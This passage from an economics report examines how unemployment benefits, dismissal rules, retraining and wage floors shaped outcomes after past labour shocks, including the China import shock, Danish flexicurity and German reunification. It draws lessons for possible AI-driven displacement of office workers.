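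In the worst case, a worker with top past earnings has lost all the skill she ever gained. She accepts only wage rates above 0.93, which about 3.4 percent of offers reach. The chance of receiving an offer in any two weeks is search effort to the power of 0.3, and her effort is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her chance of finding an acceptable job in two weeks is therefore about

0.06^0.3 × 0.034 ≈ 0.43 × 0.034 ≈ 0.015

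or 1.5 percent. In the economy without benefits, the chance for people who have been out of work for years is 15.8 percent.

Ljungqvist and Sargent then raised the amount of skill that workers risk losing in a layoff:

| Turbulence | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment with benefits | 7.0% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Unemployment without benefits | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
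| Share of the unemployed out of work for a year or more, with benefits | 1.3% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 55.6% |
| The same share without benefits | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Tax rate needed to pay for benefits | 2.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 11.7% |

The benefit system barely reacts to the first increase in turbulence, then deteriorates quickly. When Ljungqvist and Sargent increased turbulence one step further, they found no tax rate that would balance the budget, because higher unemployment required higher taxes, which made work less attractive and raised unemployment again. They compare a generous system in calm times to a "time bomb". Even the high-turbulence setting is not especially severe. In a simulated group of 629 long-serving workers who lost their jobs, about half lost more than a tenth of their skill and only 3 percent lost more than 40 percent. Real workers in Pennsylvania who lost long-held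 jobs in the 1980s later earned about 25 percent less than before.

A single shock can also do lasting damage. In another experiment, employers dismiss 18 percent of workers within two weeks, instead of the usual 0.9 percent, and everyone who becomes unemployed loses all their acquired skill. Unemployment jumps by about 16 percentage points in both economies. Without benefits it soon falls back, since people accept lower pay and start rebuilding their skills. With benefits it stays high for years, and at the worst point half of the unemployed have been out of work for at least a year, compared with 4 percent in the other economy. A government that watched only productivity would wrongly conclude that benefits had softened the shock. Average productivity among people with jobs falls less in the economy with benefits (4.7 percent after a year, against 7.2 percent), because so many of the workers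 who lost skill are not working.

The model cannot show that people would be better off without benefits, because its workers care only about their average income, so insurance against a bad year is worth nothing to them. Benefits in the model also never run out, which was close to the truth in parts of Europe but not in the United States. In 1994, a typical single worker in her fourth year without a job received 73 percent of her former take-home pay in the Netherlands, 63 percent in Germany and 9 percent in the United States.

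Workers may also respond to turbulence before they lose their jobs. Den Haan, Haefke and Ramey built a model in which workers who quit also risk losing some skill. Even if that risk is tiny, workers stay in their jobs, so fewer become unemployed and turbulence reduces unemployment. Ljungqvist and Sargent replied in *European Unemployment and Turbulence Revisited in a Matching Model* that only layoffs should destroy skill immediately. When they made that change to the same model, turbulence raised unemployment again. People stayed unemployed for longer, while the number becoming unemployed hardly changed, as in Europe in the 1980s and 1990s.

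Their assumption seems reasonable for a machinist who quits because she has found a better job, since she would be unlikely to leave if her skills were useless there. Workers in an occupation that AI was shrinking might well be afraid to quit. But fewer resignations would mean more layoffs, as in the model by Korinek and colleagues, so holding on to jobs would not keep unemployment down for long.

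### Doubts about the evidence

Howell and colleagues found that, among 20 countries in 2002, those with more generous unemployment benefits tended to have lower unemployment, the opposite of what one would expect if generous benefits were its main cause. Eleven of the countries had lower unemployment than the United States, although their benefits replaced 60 to 80 percent of take-home pay, compared with about 30 percent there. Blanchard himself, in NBER's *Explaining European Unemployment*, saw no obvious link between a country's social protection and its unemployment, and pointed to the Netherlands, which had reduced unemployment while keeping protection high.

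Ljungqvist and Sargent can explain why benefits did little harm in the 1960s, when, in their account, laid-off workers lost little skill. They have more difficulty explaining 2002, because they expected turbulence to continue. One possibility is that the successful countries had become stricter about job search, which a replacement rate does not measure.

The delay between more generous benefits and higher unemployment is also hard to explain. A 1994 OECD study found that it ranged from five to twenty years. The economist Alan Manning remarked that one could write much the same about results in the Eurovision Song Contest, implying that the link might be a coincidence. Ljungqvist and Sargent also consider the delays a coincidence. They argue that benefits had been generous long before the economy changed and exposed the problem.

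A more basic problem with the regressions is that researchers have to turn laws into numbers. Blanchard and Wolfers mostly used ratings from 1983 to 1994 to describe institutions over the whole period from 1960, so the ratings came after the shocks whose effects they were supposed to explain. The people who made the ratings also knew which countries had high unemployment. Blanchard and Wolfers warned of "research Darwinism", in which researchers keep the measures that explain unemployment well and drop the others. When they replaced the benefit ratings with OECD data, their equation fitted less well, and it fitted worse still when they let the data change over time.

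Their series for dismissal rules combines two different measures. For the later years, it uses an OECD index that covers dismissal procedures, notice, severance pay and penalties for unfair dismissal. For the 1960s and 1970s, it uses the number of months of notice or severance pay that a blue-collar worker with ten years' service would get. Even unemployment figures differ between sources, which put the fall in Dutch unemployment between 1982 and 2003 at anywhere from 4 to more than 9 percentage points.

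Governments also change institutions in response to unemployment. They may extend benefits because people cannot find work, or cut them because the cost has become too high. In the first case, unemployment leads to more generous benefits, but a regression can easily make it look as if the benefits caused the unemployment.

Howell and colleagues describe how fragile estimates of the effect of labour institutions on unemployment are. An influential 1997 study by the British economist Stephen Nickell found that seven of eight institutions had a clear effect. When Howell and three co-authors repeated it with newer measures, only one did, and only weakly. The International Monetary Fund published four versions of a similar regression in 2003. The estimated rise in unemployment from stricter dismissal rules was almost three times as large in one version as in another, and a third version showed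 a fall.

Baccaro and Rei ran 72 tests on largely the same data and found that stricter dismissal rules, higher benefits and higher labour taxes mostly went with slightly lower unemployment, though usually not by enough to rule out chance. They put more weight on policies that restrained demand, such as tight monetary policy. Central banks in the 1980s raised interest rates to bring inflation down, which made borrowing expensive and discouraged firms from investing and hiring. Blanchard and Wolfers' estimates also leave a large role for interest rates, since a five-point rise in real rates would add about 2.4 points to unemployment in an average country.

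But according to Bertola, real interest rates followed similar paths across countries. Tight money can therefore help explain why unemployment rose in the 1980s, but not why it rose so much more in Spain than in Sweden. This explanation is also compatible with Blanchard and Wolfers' theory, since high interest rates could have caused the initial job losses and long-lasting unemployment benefits could have made them persist.

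Better data have not settled the dispute. Bassanini and Duval, two economists at the OECD, used improved measures for 1982 to 2003. They again found that high benefits worsen the effects of shocks, but they found no clear effect from strict dismissal rules. Bertola extended the original analysis to 2015. In the more recent years, high replacement rates and poor coordination of pay still went with larger swings in unemployment, but the duration of benefits no longer had a clear effect. When he used the three measured shocks, they provided most of the explanatory power in those years and institutions added little.

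Bertola found that faster productivity growth reduced unemployment in the original data but went with higher unemployment in the recent data. He regards this as strange, and it may well be an accident of a few unusual years, but it makes the older estimate a poor guide to what faster growth from AI would do.

The case against high unemployment benefits is stronger than the case against strict dismissal rules, but the evidence on either is too weak to predict what a particular reform would do. Howell and colleagues accept that benefits have the most consistent effect in these studies, but doubt that the effect is as large as estimated. Studies that follow individual workers when benefits change find effects too small to explain Europe's mass unemployment.

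### Strict dismissal rules and the Danish alternative

A law that makes dismissal expensive discourages employers from laying people off, but it also makes them more careful about hiring, because a bad hire costs more to undo. Ljungqvist and Sargent find that the net effect of layoff costs on unemployment depends on how generous benefits are and how much turbulence workers face. A firm that expects its orders to recover may keep a worker it would otherwise dismiss. But if software has permanently taken over the worker's tasks, the law mostly delays the layoff, and in the meantime the firm has reason to avoid hiring anyone else.

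Countries with strict rules fared very differently after the financial crisis of 2008. In Spain, unemployment rose to about a quarter of the labour force. Spanish employers found it expensive to dismiss permanent staff, but many of their workers were on temporary contracts, which they could let expire. Germany also protects permanent staff, yet its unemployment hardly rose, partly because the state topped up the pay of people working shorter hours.

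Denmark lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily and supports the workers instead, a combination called flexicurity. Kreiner and Svarer (2022), in *Danish Flexicurity*, compare it with the United States, using figures for 2019 or the nearest available year:

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of dismissal rules, from 0 to 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Share of take-home pay replaced after three months | 83% | 57% |
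| Share replaced in the third year | 67% | 8% |
| Spending on job services and training, as a share of GDP | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Employment rate | 75% | 71% |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for over a year | 17% | 13% |

(The replacement rates are for a single person without children who earned two-thirds of the average wage. By the third year, Danes have used up their unemployment insurance and depend on means-tested aid.)

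Ljungqvist and Sargent's reasoning implies that such high benefits should produce a lot of long-term unemployment, and in Denmark they once did. Before the reforms of the 1990s, employers could already dismiss people easily and benefits were generous. Insurance officially ran out after two and a half years, but anyone who then joined a job programme qualified for another two and a half. Unemployment averaged more than 10 percent from 1980 to 1994 and peaked at 14 percent in 1993. In the early 1990s, 40 percent of recipients of unemployment insurance were either not looking for a job or not ready to start one.

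The government kept dismissal easy but shortened unemployment insurance, first to four years and later to two. It also made job programmes compulsory. An unemployed Dane now meets a caseworker within a month, who checks whether she is applying for jobs. She may have to take a short course or spend four weeks working at a firm. After about six months, she can move to a subsidised job for up to four months or begin a longer education programme. In 2021, about 12 percent of unemployed people lost some benefits for not meeting the requirements. An official at the Danish employment agency told KALW (2025), a Californian radio station, that the system is an "unwritten contract" in which people receive generous benefits and must document their job search.

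These duties address the problem in Ljungqvist and Sargent's model without removing the income support. The machinist in their model can stay at home on $700 a week and barely search while she waits for an unusually good offer. In Denmark, she would have to search, and if her skills were out of date, the state would pay for her to learn new ones. Kreiner and Svarer conclude that easy dismissal and high benefits are not enough without compulsory programmes. The fall in Danish unemployment is consistent with this, but the government shortened the benefit period around the same time, so it is unclear how much the programmes contributed.

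Denmark's reformed system was severely tested after 2008, when GDP fell further than in most countries following a housing boom and rapid wage growth that had overheated the economy. According to IZA World of Labor, which publishes economists' summaries of labour research, hiring collapsed but soon recovered, and most people who lost their jobs found new ones fairly quickly even in 2009. Long-term and youth unemployment stayed at about half the European Union average, but total employment took much longer to recover than hiring. Pay had also become more responsive since the 1980s, because unions and employers now leave more of the details to individual firms.

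Such high turnover spreads unemployment across many people for short periods, instead of concentrating it on a few for years. But it also gives firms less reason to train workers who may soon leave.

### If AI makes skills obsolete

AI could cause the kind of skill loss that Ljungqvist and Sargent describe. A translator or analyst may have spent twenty years learning to do something that software now does for almost nothing. She might refuse other work, depending on what it pays.

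The model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out this loss of skill, but a rough calculation can add it. Suppose an analyst earned $80,000, only 60 percent of her skill is useful in construction or repair work, and benefits replace 70 percent of her old pay, or $56,000. In the model's substantial scenario, pay in those occupations is 5.9 percent higher than without AI, so she could earn about $51,000 and would be better off on benefits at first. In the extreme scenario, pay is 33.6 percent higher, and she could earn about $64,000. Long-lasting benefits might therefore discourage work more under the milder shock. In the extreme scenario, her main difficulty would be getting hired at all, since Korinek and colleagues assume that office workers find it very hard to move into other occupations.

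Danish caseworkers would face the same difficulty. They can require people to apply for jobs, but they cannot create vacancies, and after 2008 they could rely on hiring to recover. Denmark spends about 1.1 percent of GDP on income support for the unemployed, on top of the 2 percent it spends on job services and training. If the number of unemployed people doubled and spending per person stayed the same, the total would rise from 3.1 to 6.2 percent of GDP, while fewer people would be paying income tax.

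Retraining would also have to achieve more than it does now. Danish unions and employers negotiate high minimum pay, and 8 percent of employees have full-time jobs that pay less than two-thirds of the median, compared with 24 percent in the United States. A laid-off analyst in the United States might find a badly paid job and learn a new trade there, while one in Denmark would more often need to learn the trade before an employer hired her.

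## Chinese import competition and the limits of a flexible labour market

American employers can dismiss staff even more easily than Danish ones, and Americans who lose their jobs get far less support. If generous benefits keep people out of work, as Ljungqvist and Sargent argue, we would expect Americans who lost their jobs to competition from Chinese factories to find new ones quickly, perhaps at lower pay.

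US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007 (both in 2007 dollars), and the growth sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Meanwhile, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. Many economists had expected the effects of import competition to spread thinly across the country, because they thought workers would move to other industries and regions.

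### How Chinese imports affected local jobs

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by people's journeys to work. They estimated how much Chinese competition each one faced:

exposure = sum over all industries of (local share of the industry's US jobs × rise in US imports from China) ÷ number of local workers

Suppose a town has 10,000 workers and 5 percent of the country's furniture jobs, and imports of Chinese furniture rise by $400 million. The town's share of the increase is $20 million, so its exposure is $2,000 per worker. Another town with as many factory workers, all in food processing, might have almost no exposure. Autor and colleagues adjusted for the amount of manufacturing in each place, so their results depend on what the factories there made.

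Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which helps American factories too. To isolate China's growing ability to export, Autor and colleagues predicted each area's exposure from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. This method more than tripled the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs. It could mislead if the same industries were declining in all these countries for another reason, such as automation. But the effect remained large when they accounted for how many local jobs consisted of routine tasks, and when they left out computers, clothing or building materials.

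If the furniture town has 15,000 residents of working age, their estimates imply these changes over ten years, compared with a similar town that faced no new competition:

| | Change in number of people |
|---|---|
| Working in manufacturing | −179 |
| Working in other sectors | −53 |
| Unemployed | +66 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +166 |
| Receiving federal disability insurance | +23 |

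People on disability insurance are also counted in one of the other rows. The loss of jobs outside manufacturing could be due to chance across all the town's residents, but it is clear among those without a college education. The estimates give no firm evidence that people moved away, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

Pay also fell slightly. Autor and colleagues compared a place more exposed to Chinese imports than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2000 and 2007, average weekly earnings fell 0.8 percent further in the more exposed place, or about $6 for someone earning $800 a week. The share of people in work fell 0.8 percentage points further. The earnings average may understate the losses because it leaves out people who no longer had jobs. Still, light regulation did not make pay flexible enough to keep those people employed.

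Many of them turned to the government instead. Payments per resident for unemployment, disability and income assistance rose by 2 to 3.5 percent more in the more exposed place. Disability insurance is meant for people whose health prevents them from working, and most who start receiving it stay on it until they retire or die. It therefore gave some displaced workers a long-term income, although the country officially supports the unemployed for only a short time.

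Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition eliminated about 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 and caused about a fifth of the decline in manufacturing's share of employment. They assume that the national effect can be inferred from differences between more and less exposed places, which would be wrong if less exposed places gained some of the jobs that others lost.

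### Who got the new jobs

The 2013 study ended before anyone could tell how long the damage would last. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019, using payroll records from 43 states linked to census and tax data. They estimated what happened in places with well above average exposure (by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread) relative to places with average exposure:

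| Per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −8 | −14 |
| Other jobs | +5 | +35 |
| All jobs | −3 | +21 |
| Share of working-age residents with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 points |

Exposed places more than made up for their lost jobs, but this took over a decade, and most of the gain came after 2014. The share of people in work stayed lower because the working-age population grew faster than the number of jobs. By 2019 this gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

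Because the data follow people as well as places, Autor and colleagues could trace where the 21 extra workers came from:

| Source of the change by 2019 | Workers per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|
| People who were under 18 in 2000 | +17 |
| Adults who had no recorded job in 2000 | +10 |
| Fewer local workers leaving for jobs elsewhere | +3 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs elsewhere | −6 |
| More local workers ending up without a recorded job | −4 |
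| Workers passing the age of 64, and rounding | +1 |

Many of the adults in the second row were immigrants taking their first American job. Per 1,000 residents, manufacturing lost 14 jobs and employment elsewhere grew by 35, but only 2 people moved from local factories into other local work. More than half of the decline in manufacturing happened because fewer young people entered it.

Of every 1,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 and were still of working age in 2019, greater exposure to import competition meant that 12 fewer worked in local factories, 16 fewer worked in another area, and 25 more had other local jobs. In total, about 3 fewer were employed, compared with about 10 fewer in 2010. Many displaced workers therefore found work again, but factory workers were only about a tenth of working-age adults, so their return to work explains very little of the local recovery.

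Their new jobs were often worse. In 2000, 84 percent of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid more than average for workers of similar ability, compared with 39 percent of workers outside manufacturing. Factory workers in places exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to move from a high-paying industry to a low-paying one. Those with mid-level pay became less likely to rise into the top third of earners, even if they stayed in manufacturing.

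The recovery favoured other groups. College graduates received more than 95 percent of the net increase in jobs, and women received almost three-quarters. Employment among people without a degree did not catch up with that in less exposed places until 2019. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and the next largest share was in shops and restaurants. Most of the net gain was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

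Public spending may have helped to create this work. Autor and colleagues suggest that because factory workers stayed and grew old where they were, their Social Security and Medicare brought money into places that were exporting less. That money paid for local health care, which attracted younger workers, and their children needed schools. If they are right, two large federal programmes supported the recovery of a lightly regulated labour market.

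Some of the population growth may have had causes that predate the import shock. Working-age population grew about 5 percent more by 2019 in the more exposed places, but only 3 percent more when Autor and colleagues controlled for population trends before 1990. However, the growth began years after the shock, which suggests that the earlier make-up of these places does not explain all of it.

People who stayed may have lacked the money to move or wanted to be near relatives. Housing also became cheaper where incomes fell, which may have encouraged them to stay. Other towns that employed similar workers may have been losing jobs to China too. The data cannot show which reason mattered most, but they contradict the expectation that easy hiring and firing would lead workers to relocate.

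### Norway, where unions set much of the pay

Norway faced the same competition with different institutions. Unions and employers bargain centrally over wages, which keeps pay differences small, and the state provides generous unemployment and disability benefits. But Norwegian firms can dismiss groups of workers fairly easily when business is bad. In *Made in China, Sold in Norway*, Balsvik, Jensen and Salvanes (2014) therefore expected Chinese imports to reduce employment but leave pay largely unchanged.

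One study applied the American method to 160 local labour markets from 1996 to 2007. For every 10,000 kroner of additional imports per worker, manufacturing employment fell by 0.125 percent of the working-age population. Among people without a college education, the number of manufacturing workers fell by 0.8 percent. The number in other private jobs rose by 0.5 percent, the number unemployed by 1.8 percent and the number outside the labour force by 0.3 percent. Several of these estimates are only weakly significant. As in the United States, people did not move away in noticeable numbers.

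Balsvik and colleagues found no effect on pay in manufacturing, as they expected under central bargaining. Across the whole private sector, however, average earnings fell by about 0.5 percent for the same rise in imports. Workers moving from factories into lower-paid services could have caused this fall without any cut in negotiated wages.

Norway lost far fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States for a given increase in imports, though it should have lost more if rigid pay forces employers to cut jobs instead of wages. At the exchange rate Balsvik and colleagues use, roughly 7,000 kroner to $1,000, Norway's loss was about 0.09 percent of the working-age population per $1,000 of imports per worker, compared with 0.6 percent in the United States. Another study they cite put Spain's loss at 1.3 percent. Pay is more regulated in both Spain and Norway than in the United States, yet Spain's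 loss was about twice the American one and Norway's about a seventh of it.

Differences in industry probably explain much of this. Norway had relatively few workers making clothes or computers, and many in food processing and shipbuilding, where Chinese exports grew less. The import measure also misses some effects of trade. Fishing towns began sending lightly processed fish to China for filleting and packing, and much of it went back to Europe for sale. In Båtsfjord, a small fishing community in the far north, the share of working-age residents employed in manufacturing fell by 12.3 percentage points from 27.5 percent in 1996.

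Norway therefore shows that a country can keep factory wages stable without disastrous job losses, at least when the shock is small, but not that central bargaining limited the losses. Despite generous benefits, some less educated workers became unemployed or left the labour force, as they did in America.

### What displaced workers lose

Studies that follow displaced workers find much larger losses than local averages, which include neighbours who kept their jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that Pennsylvanians who lost long-held jobs later earned about 25 percent less. For someone who had earned $50,000, that is $12,500 a year, or $250,000 if the loss lasts for the remaining twenty years of a career. Unemployment benefits that end after six months cover very little of that loss.

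Later research also suggests that such losses often last for years, according to a review by Dynan and colleagues. Braxton and Taska attribute nearly half of the average fall in earnings to technological change, because people who lack the skills for new jobs in their own occupation often take lower-paid work in another. Mei and Rindels estimate that workers displaced by technology suffer larger long-term losses than those displaced for other reasons.

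Telephone operators connected calls by hand until telephone companies replaced them with mechanical switches. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a decade later, operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Their job, like much office work today, existed wherever there were customers, so the harm was not limited to declining factory towns.

Job loss can also damage health. Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers rose sharply in the year after they lost their jobs and were still higher two decades later. Other researchers found more fatal drug overdoses in counties exposed to Chinese imports. Lost earnings are therefore an incomplete measure of the harm. Some of the overdoses may reflect the decline of whole communities, however, in which case they would be less likely if job losses were spread out.

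### A retraining programme for workers hurt by trade

The United States had a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It began in 1962, covered up to three years of training and gave participants longer unemployment benefits. It also offered caseworkers, help with the cost of searching for work or moving, and wage insurance for older workers. Congress let its authorisation lapse, and people who lost their jobs after 30 June 2022 cannot get help from it.

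Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme designed to return trade-displaced workers to employment, was generous to those who received it but played a minor part in the response to Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues estimated that disability payments in the affected regions rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance. This compares spending, not numbers of recipients, and disability payments last much longer, since most recipients never leave disability.

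Its training seems to have helped. Hyman (2022), whose work Dynan and colleagues summarise, estimated that the programme raised participants' wages, earnings and labour force participation over the following decade. The gain in annual earnings faded towards the end, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI speeds up that change, a single long course could lose its value sooner, and several short ones might work better.

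American training programmes have a mixed record overall. Katz and colleagues found large and lasting gains from programmes that prepare people for particular industries with strong local demand. These programmes teach occupational and social skills and help participants with problems outside the classroom. They also screen applicants before admitting them, so a government that enrolled everyone who had lost a job might get weaker results. Like the Danish job programmes, they depend on employers who are hiring.

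The evidence therefore supports retraining for some workers, but not the claim that retraining could absorb a shock of any size. The United States also spends less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average on training and job services as a share of GDP.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Dynan and colleagues describe a scenario, as an illustration, not a forecast, in which AI eliminates jobs in particular occupations across the country. Chinese imports, by contrast, hit particular places. The shock in the scenario is also larger, with AI leaving 3 million people out of work at any given time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs that Chinese competition eliminated between 2000 and 2007.

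Spreading the losses should protect local economies. Suppose a country loses 1 percent of its jobs. If all the losses are in a tenth of its towns, those towns lose 10 percent of their jobs, their shops lose customers, and house prices and tax revenue fall. If every town loses 1 percent, most local businesses will survive. Aid aimed at declining regions would also matter less, because displaced workers would live almost everywhere.

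But spreading the losses does not make it easier for a displaced worker to find a job that uses her skills. A claims clerk whose employer adopts new software could move to another city and find that insurers there had adopted it too. Few factory workers moved even when other regions were doing better, so losing the option of moving to a better job market may matter less than expected. Workers' earnings would probably still suffer, largely because employers no longer need their skills.

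The recovery in exposed places is a less reliable guide to the effects of AI automation. Their job growth depended partly on their populations growing faster than those of other places, which cannot happen everywhere at once. The new jobs also went mainly to college graduates, many of whom do office and professional work that AI can affect. Health care and schools might again provide new jobs, but only if households and governments could afford them.

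The role of young people is more likely to carry over to AI automation. More than half of the nineteen-year fall in manufacturing employment came from fewer people entering the sector, which resembles the fifteen-year decline of the invented occupation. In a three-year decline, mid-career workers would bear more of the losses. In either case, a government that looked only at total employment could mistake the arrival of new workers for the recovery of those who had lost their jobs.

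Aid that depends on why a worker lost their job would be harder to administer for AI than for trade. An insurer might lay off 50 clerks after buying new software, losing a large customer and moving some work abroad. Officials would have to decide which clerks had lost their jobs to AI, although all 50 would need new work.

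## Minimum wages and negotiated pay floors

Some of the insurer's clerks would apply to shops, warehouses and care homes, where a wage floor could keep them out of work or protect them from very low pay. The effect depends on how much their work is worth to an employer and how much of that value the employer would pay them without the floor.

### When a floor costs jobs

In a competitive labour market, many employers bid for the same workers, and pay rises until it roughly equals what the last person hired adds to an employer's income. Suppose a town's warehouses employ 1,000 people at $14 an hour, and the work of 100 of them is worth less than $15 an hour. A pay floor of $15 makes those 100 jobs unprofitable and raises the other 900 workers' pay by $1 an hour.

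The result changes if employers have power to set pay, perhaps because there are few of them or because looking for a new job is slow and costly. Suppose ten people are willing to work at a care home for $14 an hour, an eleventh wants $15, and each would bring in $20. If the home must pay everyone the same, hiring the eleventh costs $25 an hour, because it pays her $15 and each of the other ten $1 more. That exceeds the $20 she would bring in, so the home stops at ten. A legal floor of $15 forces the home to give the other ten their raise anyway, so hiring the eleventh adds only $15 to its costs, and it hires her.

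Automation can turn the second case into the first. If new equipment reduces what each carer brings in from $20 to $16, the home still keeps all eleven. If that amount falls to $14.50, the home would keep ten carers at $14 without the floor, but with the floor it would lose money on each of them. So even if a minimum wage has eliminated no jobs for years, that is weak evidence about what would happen if the value of the work dropped sharply.

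### What the floor follows

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a cashier's work for $20, and she earns the legal minimum of $15. Her employer switches to the machine once it costs less than she does. If the machine's cost falls by a share d each year and the floor rises by a share g, the number of years this takes is

ln(20/15) ÷ [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 − d)]

| Yearly fall in the machine's cost | Floor frozen at $15 | Floor follows prices, rising 2% a year | Floor follows median pay, rising 4% a year | Floor follows median pay, falling 5% a year |
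|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 years | 7 years | 5 years | Never |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 30% | 10 months | 9 months | 9 months | 11 months |

If the machine gets cheaper slowly, freezing the wage floor keeps the cashier employed nine years longer than linking it to rising median pay, although by the end her wage buys about a quarter less. If the machine's cost falls 30 percent a year, the choice of index changes how long she keeps her job by less than three months.

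If the wage floor were abolished and she were willing to work for $12, she could underbid the machine for another eleven years in the slow case, but only another seven or eight months in the fast one. When progress is that fast, the level of the floor matters less for jobs that machines can do than for the jobs that displaced workers try to enter next.

Job losses alone can also move a pay floor that is linked to median pay, because the median covers only people with jobs. Take seven workers who earn $15, $16, $18, $20, $24, $28 and $35 an hour, with a floor at 60 percent of the median, or $12. If machines replace the two lowest-paid workers, the median rises from $20 to $24 and the floor to $14.40, although nobody has had a raise. If AI replaces the two highest-paid workers instead, the median falls to $18 and the floor to $10.80. The floor then drops just as displaced professionals start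 looking for low-paid work, which makes them easier to hire but cuts the pay of people already doing that work.

### Eastern Germany after 1990

On 1 July 1990, East Germany adopted the West German Deutschmark and opened its market to Western goods. According to *Lessons from the History of European EMU* (2018), the treaty converted wages, pensions and small savings at one East German mark to one Deutschmark, and most other balances at two to one. The rate for wages was very generous. *East Germany In From the Cold* (Akerlof, Rose and colleagues, 1991) used unpublished planning data to show that East German industry had been spending an average of 3.73 marks to earn one Deutschmark in Western and developing countries.

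Sinn (2002) calculates in *Germany's Economic Unification* that hourly labour costs in eastern manufacturing rose from 7 percent of the western level before economic union to 37 percent within the year and about 72 percent by 1995. Dornbusch and Wolf (1992) report in *Economic Transition in Eastern Germany* that output per worker in the east was only about 30 percent of the western level in 1991. In March of that year, the metalworkers' union signed a contract promising pay equal to the west's by 1994.

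The people who negotiated these agreements had little reason to hold pay down. The state still owned most eastern firms, so western employers' associations bargained for them with new eastern unions advised by western ones. In Sinn's view, both sides mainly wanted to protect western jobs from cheap competition. Higher pay also helped eastern workers who expected to be laid off, because unemployment benefits depended on their last wage. The unions argued that raises would stop skilled people from moving west, but Akerlof and colleagues surveyed eastern workers and found that a lack of jobs was much more likely than low pay to make them leave.

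Burda and Hunt (2001), in *From Reunification to Economic Integration*, put the fall in eastern employment between 1989 and 1992 at 35 percent. They estimate that joblessness reached 33 percent if one counts early retirement, involuntary part-time work, job schemes and training. Their figures for the following years are:

| | 1991 | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay, as a share of the western level | 50% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
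| Output per worker, as a share of the western level | 44% | 67% | 72% | 72% |
| Registered unemployment in the east | 10.3% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 19.0% |

(Their estimate of productivity in 1991 is higher than Dornbusch and Wolf's, partly because they value output at 1995 prices.)

By 1996 productivity seemed to have caught up with pay, but much of the improvement came from firms dismissing their less productive workers. Productivity figures cover only people who still have jobs, so a wage floor can look more affordable after it has put others out of work.

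Western Germany paid for much of the damage. Transfers in 1991 equalled three-quarters of eastern output and 5.5 percent of western output, according to Dornbusch and Wolf. They exceeded 1.5 trillion Deutschmarks between 1990 and 2000, and Burda and Hunt attribute 40 to 45 percent of the yearly net burden to social benefits. The Economics Observatory's *Germany’s reunification* puts the total over three decades at €2 trillion.

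The pay agreements soon broke down. In 1993 employers' federations abandoned signed contracts, some firms illegally paid less than the agreed wage, and new firms declined to join the federations. The share of eastern employees whose employers belonged to a federation fell from 76 percent in 1993 to 34 percent in 2000. The pay floor had become flexible because firms escaped it, but most of the job losses had happened by then.

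### Wages, the currency and lost customers

Akerlof and colleagues estimated which East German industrial firms could have covered their day-to-day costs at world prices and October 1990 wages. These firms employed 8 percent of industrial workers. The share would have risen to 12 percent with a 10 percent wage cut, to 37 percent if labour costs had been halved, and to 77 percent if they had been cut by three-quarters. Wages were therefore far too high for the equipment and products these firms had, but moderate wage restraint would have saved few of them.

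The collapse also began before the metalworkers' contract promised equal pay. Industrial output fell 35 percent in July 1990, eight months before that contract. Producer prices roughly halved that month while wages stayed the same, so labour became about twice as expensive relative to the value of what it produced. AI could have a similar effect on a translation agency if it suddenly halved the price clients pay per page.

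This timing suggests that the conversion rate was to blame, but Dornbusch and Wolf doubt that a different rate would have helped for long. They argue that unions were aiming for western pay whatever the starting point, so a lower initial wage would only have led to larger raises. Zank, who reconstructed the negotiations from original documents, found that many officials knew that converting wages at one to one would do harm, but few dared to oppose a popular demand.

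Firms were losing customers too. East Germans switched quickly to Western goods. In a September 1990 survey of eastern grocery shops, local products made up 24 percent of sugar sales and 4 percent of coffee and cocoa sales. Exports held up better at first. From July to November 1990, sales abroad (excluding West Germany) were still at 88.5 percent of their level a year earlier, although many of these sales lost money and depended on subsidies. The collapse of trade with other former socialist countries therefore cannot explain the first plunge in output, but it made the next years worse.

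The Czech economy is a useful comparison with East Germany's because it started from a similar position and also lost its socialist trading partners. The government devalued the currency sharply, and Czech wages stayed at roughly a tenth of the East German level. Employment fell by about 9 percent between 1990 and 1992, according to figures in Burda and Hunt. Low wages probably did much to limit the fall, though Czech consumers also lacked the sudden spending power and easy access to Western shops that East Germans had. But cheap labour also let Czech firms put off reorganising, and their banks' bad loans contributed to a crisis in 1996 and 1997.

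Economists disagree more about the long run. Sinn blames high wages for the end of eastern Germany's catch-up after 1996. Hunt (2009, *What Happened to the Blooming Landscapes?*) replies that inflation should gradually have brought excessive wages down once collective bargaining had collapsed. Labour costs rose instead, apparently because productivity did. She thinks the loss of educated young people and poorly targeted subsidies are more plausible causes. In 2001, she and Burda were inclined to think that wages were too high, but their tests for harmful wage floors were inconclusive. Low-paid workers in the east had received the largest raises and lost the most jobs, but low-paid workers in the west had also lost more jobs than others, without getting larger raises.

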